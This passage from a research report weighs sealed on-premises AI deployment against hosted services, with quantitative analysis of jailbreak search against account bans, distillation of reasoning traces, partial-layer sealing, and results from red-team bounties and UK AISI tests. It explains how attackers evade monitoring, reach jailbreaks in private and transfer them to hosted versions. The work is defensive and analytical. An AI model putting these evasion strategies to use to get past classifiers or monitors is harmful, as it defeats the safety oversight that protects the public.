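Queries that neither find a jailbreak nor end the account don't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio of p to b. If one query in 100,000 finds a jailbreak and one in 1,000 ends the account, the attacker has about a 1% chance of success per account. On a sealed copy without monitoring, b is zero and the formula gives 1, so the attacker eventually succeeds. This takes 100,000 queries on average, with a 95% chance of success within about 300,000. At 2,000 tokens a query, the server assumed earlier would process 100,000 queries in under six hours.

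The difference between 1% and certainty is the strongest theoretical case that provider-side controls matter more than secrecy of the weights, but it depends on the numbers chosen. Monitoring and bans make a large difference only if the developer has already made jailbreaks rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, about half of attacks succeed within ten attempts, which would correspond to a p of nearly 7% if the attempts were independent. With the same b, the attacker would then succeed before a ban more than 98% of the time, and a sealed copy would be only slightly riskier than a hosted one.

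A provider also loses some of the advantage if it waits for several flags before closing an account. If each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged, closing an account at the tenth flag rather than the first raises the attacker's chance of success per account from 1% to about 9%.

**New accounts.** An attacker who can open another account after each ban will eventually succeed, as on the sealed copy, and still needs 100,000 queries on average. The attacker must also replace about 100 closed accounts (b divided by p). That is a small obstacle if an account requires only a dollar and an invented name, but it may be impossible if an account requires a verified company and a signed contract. Carlini and colleagues point out a similar problem with per-user limits, which is that a provider has to pool everybody's queries to stop one attacker from posing as many users, and pooling creates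 privacy risks.

The lack of a ban therefore matters more in the sealed case than it first appears. A bank or ministry that buys an appliance has a known identity and could not easily return under other names. A ban would work best on this sort of customer, if the developer could see a reason to impose one.

**Attempts that depend on each other.** The formula assumes that every query has the same independent chance of success, p, but real searches can do better or worse than this. A search program can learn from near misses, which raises p as it goes along. It can also get stuck on variations of an idea that will never work, so that the thousandth attempt adds almost nothing to the first. On a hosted service, the developer may also lower p by patching a weakness while the attacker is still exploring it. A sealed copy that receives no updates does not change, so whatever the recipient learns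 about it remains true.

If no input within the attacker's reach would work, p is zero and more queries don't help. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a jailbreak the search can find and an even chance that it has none. Unlimited queries would then give the attacker a 50% chance of success. The attacker can't be sure which case applies, although 300,000 independent failures would suggest that p is below about one in 100,000. The practical difficulty for a developer is that it has to test the model before shipping it, probably with fewer attempts than a recipient could make in a year.

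Bans affect distillation differently from jailbreak search, because each answer adds a little to the training data and no single query is enough. If each query carries a one in 1,000 risk of closing the account, an account lasts 1,000 queries on average, so 16 million exchanges would use up about 16,000 accounts. The true risk per query could be much lower, because harmless questions contain nothing for a classifier to flag. Without monitoring, one customer with one machine could collect the same material, and the remaining limit would be how much a student model can learn from it.

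## Experiments on distillation: how much capability outputs carry

The recipient of a sealed model can always collect its answers and have it grade another model's work. The recipient may also get reasoning traces and logits if the developer releases them. A student model learns differently from each of these outputs, and some are much more useful to someone who can keep sending queries.

### Four ways to train a student

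The simplest method is to send the teacher prompts, save its answers and train the student to reproduce them. The student has usually already been pretrained, so it can write and needs only further training, called supervised fine-tuning. At each position in an answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability. The training program takes the probability p of the token the teacher wrote and computes a loss, −log p. If the teacher's reply to a parcel complaint begins "We are sorry" and the student gave "sorry" a 10% chance, the loss for that token is 2.3. At 80%, it would be 0.2. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next token.

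The attacker can gather all the answers before training starts and reuse them to train any number of student models. If a provider closes the account after 50,000 answers, the attacker can still train on those answers.

Training on reasoning traces works the same way, except that the student learns to reproduce the trace as well as the answer. Suppose a puzzle has the answer 17. A student trained only on the answer learns to write "17" after that puzzle. If it is trained on the trace as well, it also learns to set up the equation, find mistakes and check the result, which helps with other puzzles.

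A teacher can also score the student's own answers. The student answers each prompt several times, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it produces instead of copying examples. Frontier Model Forum describes prompts that also make the teacher explain its criteria, how it finds errors and how it weighs different factors. Attackers can use these explanations as training data.

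This method needs new queries throughout training because the student's attempts change as it improves. With 10,000 prompts, eight attempts at each and 100 rounds, the teacher would make eight million judgments. At 500 tokens each, the server assumed earlier (10,000 tokens a second) would produce them in under five days. On a hosted service, rate caps would delay every round, and a ban halfway through would stop the training. This method therefore gains the most from unlimited local access. The attacker could train its own grader on saved judgments, but that grader would be least reliable on new kinds of attempt. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the attacker doesn't need the teacher's judgment.

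Logits let the student match all the teacher's probabilities at once. After "Your parcel is", the teacher might give "delayed" 60%, "late" 30% and "lost" 10%. A saved answer contains only one of these words, while the logits give all three percentages. The usual loss sums p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree on every token.

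If the developer hides the logits, a recipient can estimate them by sampling the same next token repeatedly. Measuring a token probability of 60% to within three points would take about 1,000 samples, so measuring every position in a 500-token answer would take about 500,000. Even a recipient with no query cap would probably do this only for a few important positions.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

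Early results suggested that training on answers achieved little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning, the trained models closed little or none of the gap. They had learned to sound confident and well organised. More imitation data barely improved them, while starting from a larger base model helped much more.

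In the same experiments, however, the student did improve at one type of factual question when the team trained it on ChatGPT's answers to questions of that type. A recipient who wanted a single skill could therefore have succeeded even with 2023 methods.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that reasoning ability could pass to much smaller models. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* describes how it used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems with traces, and DeepSeek discarded the attempts at those problems that ended in wrong answers. It then fine-tuned six open models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on these examples. The 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, against 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by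 reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, scored 47.0%.

A sealed copy on the server assumed earlier could generate 800,000 examples in less than six days. This assumes about 6,100 tokens per trace, the average that *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports for a sample of R1's traces. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had every trace in full, so its result is close to the best an attacker could hope for. Hiding the traces removes the part of the data that distinguished DeepSeek's method from the imitation of 2023.

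The results also depend heavily on the student's size and on the test. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, it scored 81.4% and R1 scored 91.6%. On JEEBench, which adds physics and chemistry, it scored 32.6% and R1 scored 87.1%.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple measured how these factors combine in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students on the logits of many teachers, with models of up to 12.6 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the students' loss on ordinary text. In simplified form it is

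student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of training tokens and g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments.

More queries raise D, which shrinks only the second term in the bracket. If the first term is nine times as large as the second, infinite data would reduce the bracket by only a tenth. To reduce it further, the attacker needs a larger student. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a student can learn less from a better teacher if the teacher is too far ahead of it. They studied small models trained from scratch on logits, so their constants wouldn't apply to an attacker who fine-tunes a large open model on answers, though the diminishing returns probably would.

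### What the hidden trace is worth

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a student loses when it is trained without the teacher's reasoning trace. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, on 10,000 questions with R1's outputs. They trained some students on R1's answers alone, others on the answers and short summaries of its reasoning, and a further group on traces that a separate model had reconstructed from the answers and summaries.

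| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| Answers and R1's real traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |

Training on answers alone made this student worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was already well tuned for such tests and that training on short answers disrupted its step-by-step reasoning. A different student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained about two points on MATH500 from answers and 22 from the real traces. Both results are encouraging for a developer who keeps the trace inside the TEE.

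Training on reconstructed traces recovered part of the loss. When the target was GPT-5 mini, a closed OpenAI model, the Qwen student scored 77.6% on MATH500 and 42.3% on JEEBench, compared with 56.8% and 11.7% when it was trained on answers and summaries. But the model that reconstructed the traces had learned from R1's traces, and a student trained directly on R1's traces scored slightly higher, at 79.8% and 44.8%. GPT-5 mini and R1 were about equally good at these problems, so an attacker with access to R1 had no need to query GPT-5 mini.

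The results were more favourable to the attacker when the reconstructing model had learned from DeepSeek's weak 1.5-billion-parameter student instead. The Qwen student then scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% when it was trained on the weak model's own traces. So querying a sealed model should be most worthwhile when it is much more capable than any model the recipient can download.

More queries also helped, though not on every test. As Zhang and colleagues increased the number of queries to GPT-5 mini from 5,000 to 10,000 and then 15,000, the distilled model's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% to 77.6% and then 80.8%. Its JEEBench score rose from 38.8% to 47.3% over the same range, still far below GPT-5 mini's 82.4%, and its score on a coding test fell slightly. Collecting 10,000 answers cost $70.13, so a query cap would have to be very strict to prevent an experiment of this size.

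OpenAI ran a larger comparison on a more dangerous skill, described in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Each training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users normally see, which is the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the teacher was a model of the same class as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra and worked on programming and defensive security tasks.

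OpenAI then gave the students some light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It tested them before and after on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro. These are the scores that 日本時事新聞 reports for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Visible outputs only | With exact traces |
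|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At this budget, the traces helped on both tests and at both stages. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports that the advantage persisted at higher budgets after the reinforcement learning. At low budgets it could reverse. With about 16,000 tokens to reason in, the student trained on visible outputs scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the one trained with traces scored 13.6%. This may be because full traces teach a student to reason at length, which is a handicap when it has to stop early.

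OpenAI concludes that protecting the trace limits how much capability passes to a student. The scores support this but show that the limit is partial. After reinforcement learning, the student without traces scored higher on both tests than the student with traces had before reinforcement learning. That training rewarded correct answers, so an attacker with suitable problems could do it without the teacher. 日本時事新聞 gives no score for a student with no distillation, so it's hard to judge how much the visible outputs contributed. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its hidden traces are worth protecting.

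Researchers still disagree about how much of a student's reasoning ability comes from distillation and how much from reinforcement learning. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that studies comparing the two methods conflict, which makes it unclear why a leading model's traces are valuable. With DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight models, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment, on SEC-bench Pro, the reinforcement learning added more than the traces did.

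In OpenAI's study, the teacher did tasks that it would do for any customer. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many such harmless outputs may learn skills that also work for attacks. Keeping the trace inside the TEE would help, but a model working as an agent must still send commands to the recipient's own tools, which reveals the tool interactions that were part of OpenAI's baseline.

### Models with only some layers sealed

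*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest laboratory match to a sealed model on a customer's premises. Because running a whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is slow, the vendor hides only some of the layers there and gives the customer the rest. Exposing those layers also lets customers fine-tune the model for their own work.

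A language model processes text through a stack of similar layers, 80 of them in Llama 2 70B. Huang and colleagues compared three main options for which layers to hide. DarkneTZ, an existing design, hid only the last layer. SOLID, their own design, hid the one or two layers nearest the input. The third option hid the whole model.

Their attacker knew the model's architecture and held the exposed weights. It put random numbers in place of the hidden weights and trained this replica on the original's answers to 51,000 prompts, half from a general collection of instructions and half from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The team then divided the replica's score on each test by the original's and averaged the results:

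| Model | Last layer hidden | Bottom one or two layers hidden | Every layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding the last layer protected very little. The replica of Llama 2 70B reached 97% of the original's score on MMLU, 80% on school mathematics and 59% on coding, but only 40% on one test of factual questions. The replica of Llama 2 7B beat the original on MMLU, probably because so much of its training data came from that benchmark.

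Hiding two bottom layers of Llama 2 70B, about 2.5% of the model, stopped the attack as effectively as hiding all 80. Every later layer depends on the output of the bottom ones, so an error there affects the rest of the model. Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised network of infinite depth. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, hiding a single layer worked well before roughly the fourteenth layer and less well after it.

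The result held for two other attacks on Llama 2 70B. One trained only the replacement layers, and the other matched the vectors that the hidden layers passed to the exposed ones. Both recovered about 78% with the last layer hidden and about 22% with the bottom layers hidden.

Increasing the number of prompts to 500,000 raised recovery only from 25.3% to 25.8% for Llama 2 7B with its bottom layer hidden, but from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden. At 500 tokens an answer, the server assumed earlier would generate 500,000 answers in about seven hours. At least with this attack, unlimited queries therefore further weaken a design that hides the last layer but do almost nothing against one that hides the bottom layer.

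The figures for a fully hidden model mostly reflect how the attacker built the replica, so they are weaker evidence for sealing than they appear. With every layer hidden, the attacker started with 70 billion random parameters and tried to train them to produce language from 51,000 examples. Meta used about two trillion tokens to pretrain Llama 2. No set of 51,000 answers could have replaced that pretraining, whichever model wrote them.

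The individual scores confirm that this replica learned almost nothing. It scored zero or close to it on coding, mathematics and factual recall, and well above zero only on multiple-choice tests. Guessing on a test with two options gets half the questions right on average, which is about 63% of the score of an original that gets 80%. On PIQA, one such test, the replica of the fully hidden Llama 2 70B got 63% of the original's score. An average of 22.8% is roughly what guessing would produce.

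The recipient of a sealed model would begin with a capable open model instead of random weights, as DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhang's team did. Huang and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence about which layers a vendor can safely expose, but poor evidence about how well a fully sealed model resists distillation. Their scores also don't measure whether customers who can fine-tune most of a partly sealed model's layers can train away its refusals, which they probably can.

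### A student compared with stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities nobody thought to ask about. A student model mostly learns what its training prompts cover, and usually learns it less well than the teacher. Its score can trail the teacher's by a few points, as with DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student on AIME, or by more than 30, as with Zhang's Qwen student on JEEBench.

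The thief needs only hardware that can hold the model, which means a terabyte of memory for a trillion weights at one byte each. A distiller has to generate data and then train a student model on it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a student with 32 billion weights, trained once on the 32 billion tokens from the earlier estimate, would need about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Eight GPUs that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 22 days, and any reinforcement learning would add to that. Distillation on this scale is a serious project for a small company but a minor one for a bank or a ministry, and it costs a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on pretraining.

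A student model may be more convenient to possess than stolen weights, because it might never acquire the refusal training that a thief would have to remove. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) provides evidence on what else passes from teacher to student. CTGT, a company that sells customised models, trained American open models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. The teacher's measured censorship was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions, but every student's stayed at the level of its base model. One of the company's models scored 83.6% on a financial reasoning test, slightly above the open model Kimi K3.

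Political censorship differs from refusing to help with a weapon, and a student trained on financial data would have little chance to pick up either. But a distiller chooses the prompts, and one who wants the teacher's skills without its refusals would likewise choose prompts that rarely elicit refusals. The student would keep only whatever refusals its base model had.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on its own outputs, and it reached the same score as one that had learned from the stronger teacher, DeepSeek. Without that comparison, they might have credited the whole improvement to DeepSeek. An attacker who wants one narrow skill may sometimes get the same benefit by carefully training an open model, without querying the sealed model.

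### A lead of about four months

Anyone can download an open model, so theft and distillation matter only to the extent that the sealed model is better than open ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a model sealed into an appliance on its release date has a general advantage over open models for about four months, although the appliance may run for years.

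Distillation takes up much of the four months before open models catch up with the teacher. Generating 32 billion tokens takes 37 days at the speed assumed earlier, and training takes another 22, which leaves about two months. The student would probably be weaker than the teacher, so open models would catch up with it sooner. A thief who took the weights on the first day would have the full four months. By this measure, sealing gives the developer a few months of exclusive use, and unlimited queries shorten that period.

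The lag is less reassuring for particular skills, because the gap in one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, can be much larger than the gap in general ability. Someone with four months of access to such a skill could do a lot of damage before defenders caught up. A developer may also have trained a sealed model on private data, such as a drug company's failed experiments, that no open model will ever be trained on. Distillation could extract some of that knowledge however old the sealed model was.

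The lag between open and closed models also depends on distillation. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI believes that people connected with Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi models, were central to an extraction campaign that OpenAI stopped in September 2026. If open models keep pace partly by learning from closed ones, better protection of the closed models would lengthen the lag, and more would be lost if a sealed copy were distilled.

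## Experiments on jailbreak search: effort, flags and patching

Developers often test their safeguards by paying people to attack them, which they call red teaming. The testers have permission, so they presumably keep their accounts however many flags they raise. This makes red teaming a fair approximation of an attack on a sealed copy with its safety classifiers inside the seal, because in both cases the attacker has to get past the refusals and the classifiers but doesn't have to worry about a ban.

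### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by prototype classifiers. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours searching for jailbreaks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No tester got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no tester got more than six.

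One attack seemed to succeed, but it relied on a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. On a hosted service, the developer can fix such a bug as soon as someone reports it. In an air-gapped copy, the bug would remain until the next update, and a recipient exploiting it would have no reason to report it.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built lighter classifiers, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The thousands of hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, so they don't show how well the lighter classifiers would have held up.

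In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack four later Anthropic systems, this time with eight questions. The first system checks prompts and answers separately. The second has a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. The third uses a small classifier to screen everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth replaces the small classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run.

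An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The last column of the table shows how many attacks got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
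| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 | 4 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0 |

The four attacks on the first system took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates, and the one on the second took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside it found some, which took automated tools and a lot of effort.

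The clearest improvement is the drop in added computing. The fourth system adds less than 1%, if the first added about as much as the 2025 classifiers. This would matter to a recipient who has to run the classifiers on their own machines.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of one in 36,000, which would be worse than the first system's one in 53,000. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the bounty's terms and questions between rounds.

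The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth system, making about two attempts a minute. The server assumed earlier could process 198,000 queries of 2,000 tokens in 11 hours. A shortage of good ideas therefore limited the testers long before the number of available queries could have. Removing the query cap helps an attacker much more if software can generate the ideas.

### Hours of expert work

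The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the strength of safeguards by how long experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

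In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, said the team broke one model in about 10 minutes and another, released six months later, in over seven hours. The team broke the first with a public attack it already knew, so the difference in time partly reflects the difference between using an old attack and finding a new one. The comparison also covers only two models.

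Protection also varies widely within a single model. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others' took about five hours. Davies attributed the improvement mainly to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers. In a competition that the institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

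The protection of a customer's sealed model therefore depends heavily on whether the developer shipped the classifiers with it, not just on how advanced the model is. Google and Cirrascale don't say whether their Gemini products include the classifiers.

Some jailbreaks reported in 2026 were also found within hours. UK AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before that model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

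The recipient of a sealed copy would probably need longer to find a jailbreak than UK AISI's team, which has years of practice and unusual access. When the team tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI shared its internal policies and its monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off some mitigations and enforcement. A recipient whose copy isn't monitored would also face no enforcement, but wouldn't see the policies or the monitoring models' reasoning.

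That information seems to help a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's own testers can see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which makes jailbreaks easier to find. Outside testers learned at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request, which OpenAI says let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary users could. A developer that ships a sealed model could make the search harder by returning the same message whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the request.

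Astra did better than its predecessors in these tests. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that got past OpenAI's policies and left the model able to do the forbidden work. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploiting software, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

One measured part of those searches used the equivalent of about 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. This counts only the model under attack, not the models generating the attacks. An appliance with eight GPUs would take nearly three years to do as much at A100 speed, or about seven months if its GPUs were five times as fast. So a large developer can search for jailbreaks more thoroughly before shipping a model than a customer with one machine could in months.

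But newer models aren't always harder to break. In documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says it adjusted the models' refusals in response. If a developer sealed a version with such a regression and noticed it only later, the customer would keep the weaker model until the next update.

### Automated search and the flags it raises

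In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated search that found universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The search took roughly 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars. It raised so many flags that the researchers recommend monitoring across batches of queries.

The example server described earlier would take about 37 to 44 hours to process that many queries at 2,000 tokens each. It might take less time, because the server can stop generating an answer once a classifier blocks it. A customer could leave the search running over a weekend, and wouldn't pay the few hundred dollars if the appliance had a fixed price.

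A single flag is weak evidence of what a user is doing. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, 800,000 ordinary queries would produce about 400 flags. A bank that runs the model around the clock would raise flags every day without doing anything wrong. An automated search stands out because a much larger share of its queries get blocked and the blocked queries have something in common. To notice this, somebody has to keep records and compare many of them, perhaps across several accounts.

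On a sealed copy without monitoring, the flags never reach the developer, so it can't make that comparison. Even if the classifier blocks nearly every query, the search will still run to the end.

Smaller searches can also succeed. In a demonstration that the New York Times attended, experts from the institute got a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon after sending it thousands of automated questions. The newspaper agreed not to name the model, so it's unclear how strong the model's safeguards were. At the speed assumed here, a server would process 10,000 such questions in just over half an hour.

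### Patching from a few examples

Developers don't expect to block every jailbreak in advance. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it tries to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers publicly broke one leading defence within hours of its release. The paper tests whether a developer could instead watch for successful attacks and quickly block similar ones.

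The study used six known kinds of attack against three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones. For each kind, the defence received a few successful examples, and a language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of them. The study then compared five ways of using this material. Retraining the classifier that screens prompts worked best.

Patching against a single example of each kind of attack reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average. It reduced the success rate of modified versions, which stood in for attackers adapting to the patch, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

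The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop the answer. That is reasonable for a hosted service that keeps logs, although the developer still has to find the jailbreak among millions of exchanges. Without logs, the developer has no first example and can't use the method.

If somebody jailbreaks the hosted version, the developer can retrain its classifiers and include them in the next release for sealed customers. Air-gapped customers would get them with their next update or replacement server. This process misses attacks that customers develop privately on sealed copies, which may be the most effective ones because customers can work on them undisturbed for months.

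The sealed copy gets easier to break over time because other people keep publishing attacks. UK AISI succeeded in 10 minutes with a known attack, which shows how little work remains once someone else has done the search. A recipient who finds no jailbreak in the first month can wait and try newly published attacks in the sixth month.

OpenAI's tests suggest how much better an updated model can resist jailbreaks than an old one. The company had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak its past models, then gave the same prompts to several generations of models without the surrounding classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the "high risk" biology prompts and 59.0% of the cyber prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

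This comparison exaggerates the typical difference because OpenAI chose prompts that would work on the older models. But a customer attacking an old sealed copy would choose attacks the same way. The developer's best protection is to limit how long a copy can run without an update. None of the on-premises products described earlier has a published update deadline.

### From the local copy to the hosted one

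A recipient can also use a sealed copy to prepare an attack on the hosted version, which may be newer, faster or connected to tools that the local copy lacks. A dishonest employee might want to sell a jailbreak to people who have no local copy. The attacker can search in private, where failed attempts don't alert the hosted service, and send it only the finished jailbreak. The jailbreak is often just text, so it could leave an air-gapped building on a sheet of paper.

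Bans offer little protection at that point. At the rate assumed earlier, one ban per 1,000 queries, a jailbreak that works half the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding before the account is banned. The developer didn't see the hundreds of thousands of failed attempts that would have warned it, because they all happened on the customer's machine.

If the local and hosted versions of a model run the same weights, classifiers and hidden instructions, a jailbreak for one should work on the other. Any randomness in the answers would only make the attacker try a few more times. Whether a jailbreak would transfer is uncertain when the two versions differ. The published tests give indirect evidence on this, because they compare different models, not local and hosted versions of the same one.

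More than 80% of OpenAI's biology prompts must have worked on both GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, two neighbouring generations, which refused 11.5% and 5.8% of them respectively. OpenAI selected these prompts for their success against older models, which inflates the figure. Only 2.7% worked on Astra, which OpenAI had trained to resist such attacks. Half the prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI hadn't used in that training, so Astra had not simply memorised those.

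Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that general methods carry over between models more widely than individual prompts do. Each of the six kinds of attack had some success on all three models tested, except for one kind that failed on GPT-4o. A customer could therefore learn from a sealed copy which kinds of attack are promising, even if the exact wording had to change for the hosted version.

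Whether a jailbreak found on the sealed copy also works on the hosted service probably depends largely on whether the two share classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the classifier's strength the main factor in a whole system's robustness, more important than the choice of model. A developer could use different classifiers on its hosted service, or keep an extra one that it never ships. A jailbreak perfected on the sealed copy would then have to get past at least one classifier that the attacker had no chance to study.

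Updates make a sealed model harder to jailbreak but much more useful for rehearsing attacks on the developer's hosted model. This is true of an AWS AI Factory that receives new Claude models as they reach AWS's cloud. An air-gapped Gemini server that falls a year behind is easy to break, but it is a poor guide to Google's current hosted model. If the developer spots a jailbreak on its hosted service and blocks it, an attacker can test ways round the patch on their own copy only if that copy has received the patch too.

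The hosted service still has some protection, since an attacker who uses the jailbreak repeatedly gives the developer examples to learn from. Rapid response could then shorten the jailbreak's useful life to days or weeks. An attacker who needs only a few answers might get them before the jailbreak stops working.

### What the seal still prevents

With open weights, an attacker doesn't need to search for a jailbreak. Davies said that safeguards had improved much less for models whose weights attackers can change, because attackers can remove those safeguards. The Llama 2 experiments described earlier showed how cheaply this can be done.

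Some developers hope to avoid the problem by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight models of proteins, but might not last if someone trained the model further. Someone with the weights and the missing data can train the knowledge back in, which the recipient of a sealed copy can't do, though they can include documents in a prompt.

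An attacker who can't switch off the classifiers or read the model's internal values can only make black-box attempts. According to the defenders' studies, these take from 10 minutes to more than 100 hours of skilled work, depending on the model and the subject.

Jailbreaking a sealed model can cost little more than retraining an open one. UK AISI's automated search cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as retraining Llama 2. That figure excludes the expertise needed to develop the search, while fine-tuning an open model is a routine skill. Once someone publishes a working search tool, attackers need less expertise, so this advantage of sealing also shrinks.

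Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack designed to evade the classifiers and to 49% under another. Retraining an open model avoids this loss because the attacker no longer has to disguise anything. Defenders also can't rely on jailbreaks to cause it. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, and the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that Penligent describes appeared not to reduce performance on public hacking tests.

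The seal also limits how far the damage spreads. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open model can upload the result, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it indefinitely. A jailbreak for a sealed model is useful only to people who can reach a copy or hosted version on which it still works. The developer can patch the jailbreak in a later release, and it then stops working for recipients who accept the update.

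## What monitoring has caught on hosted APIs

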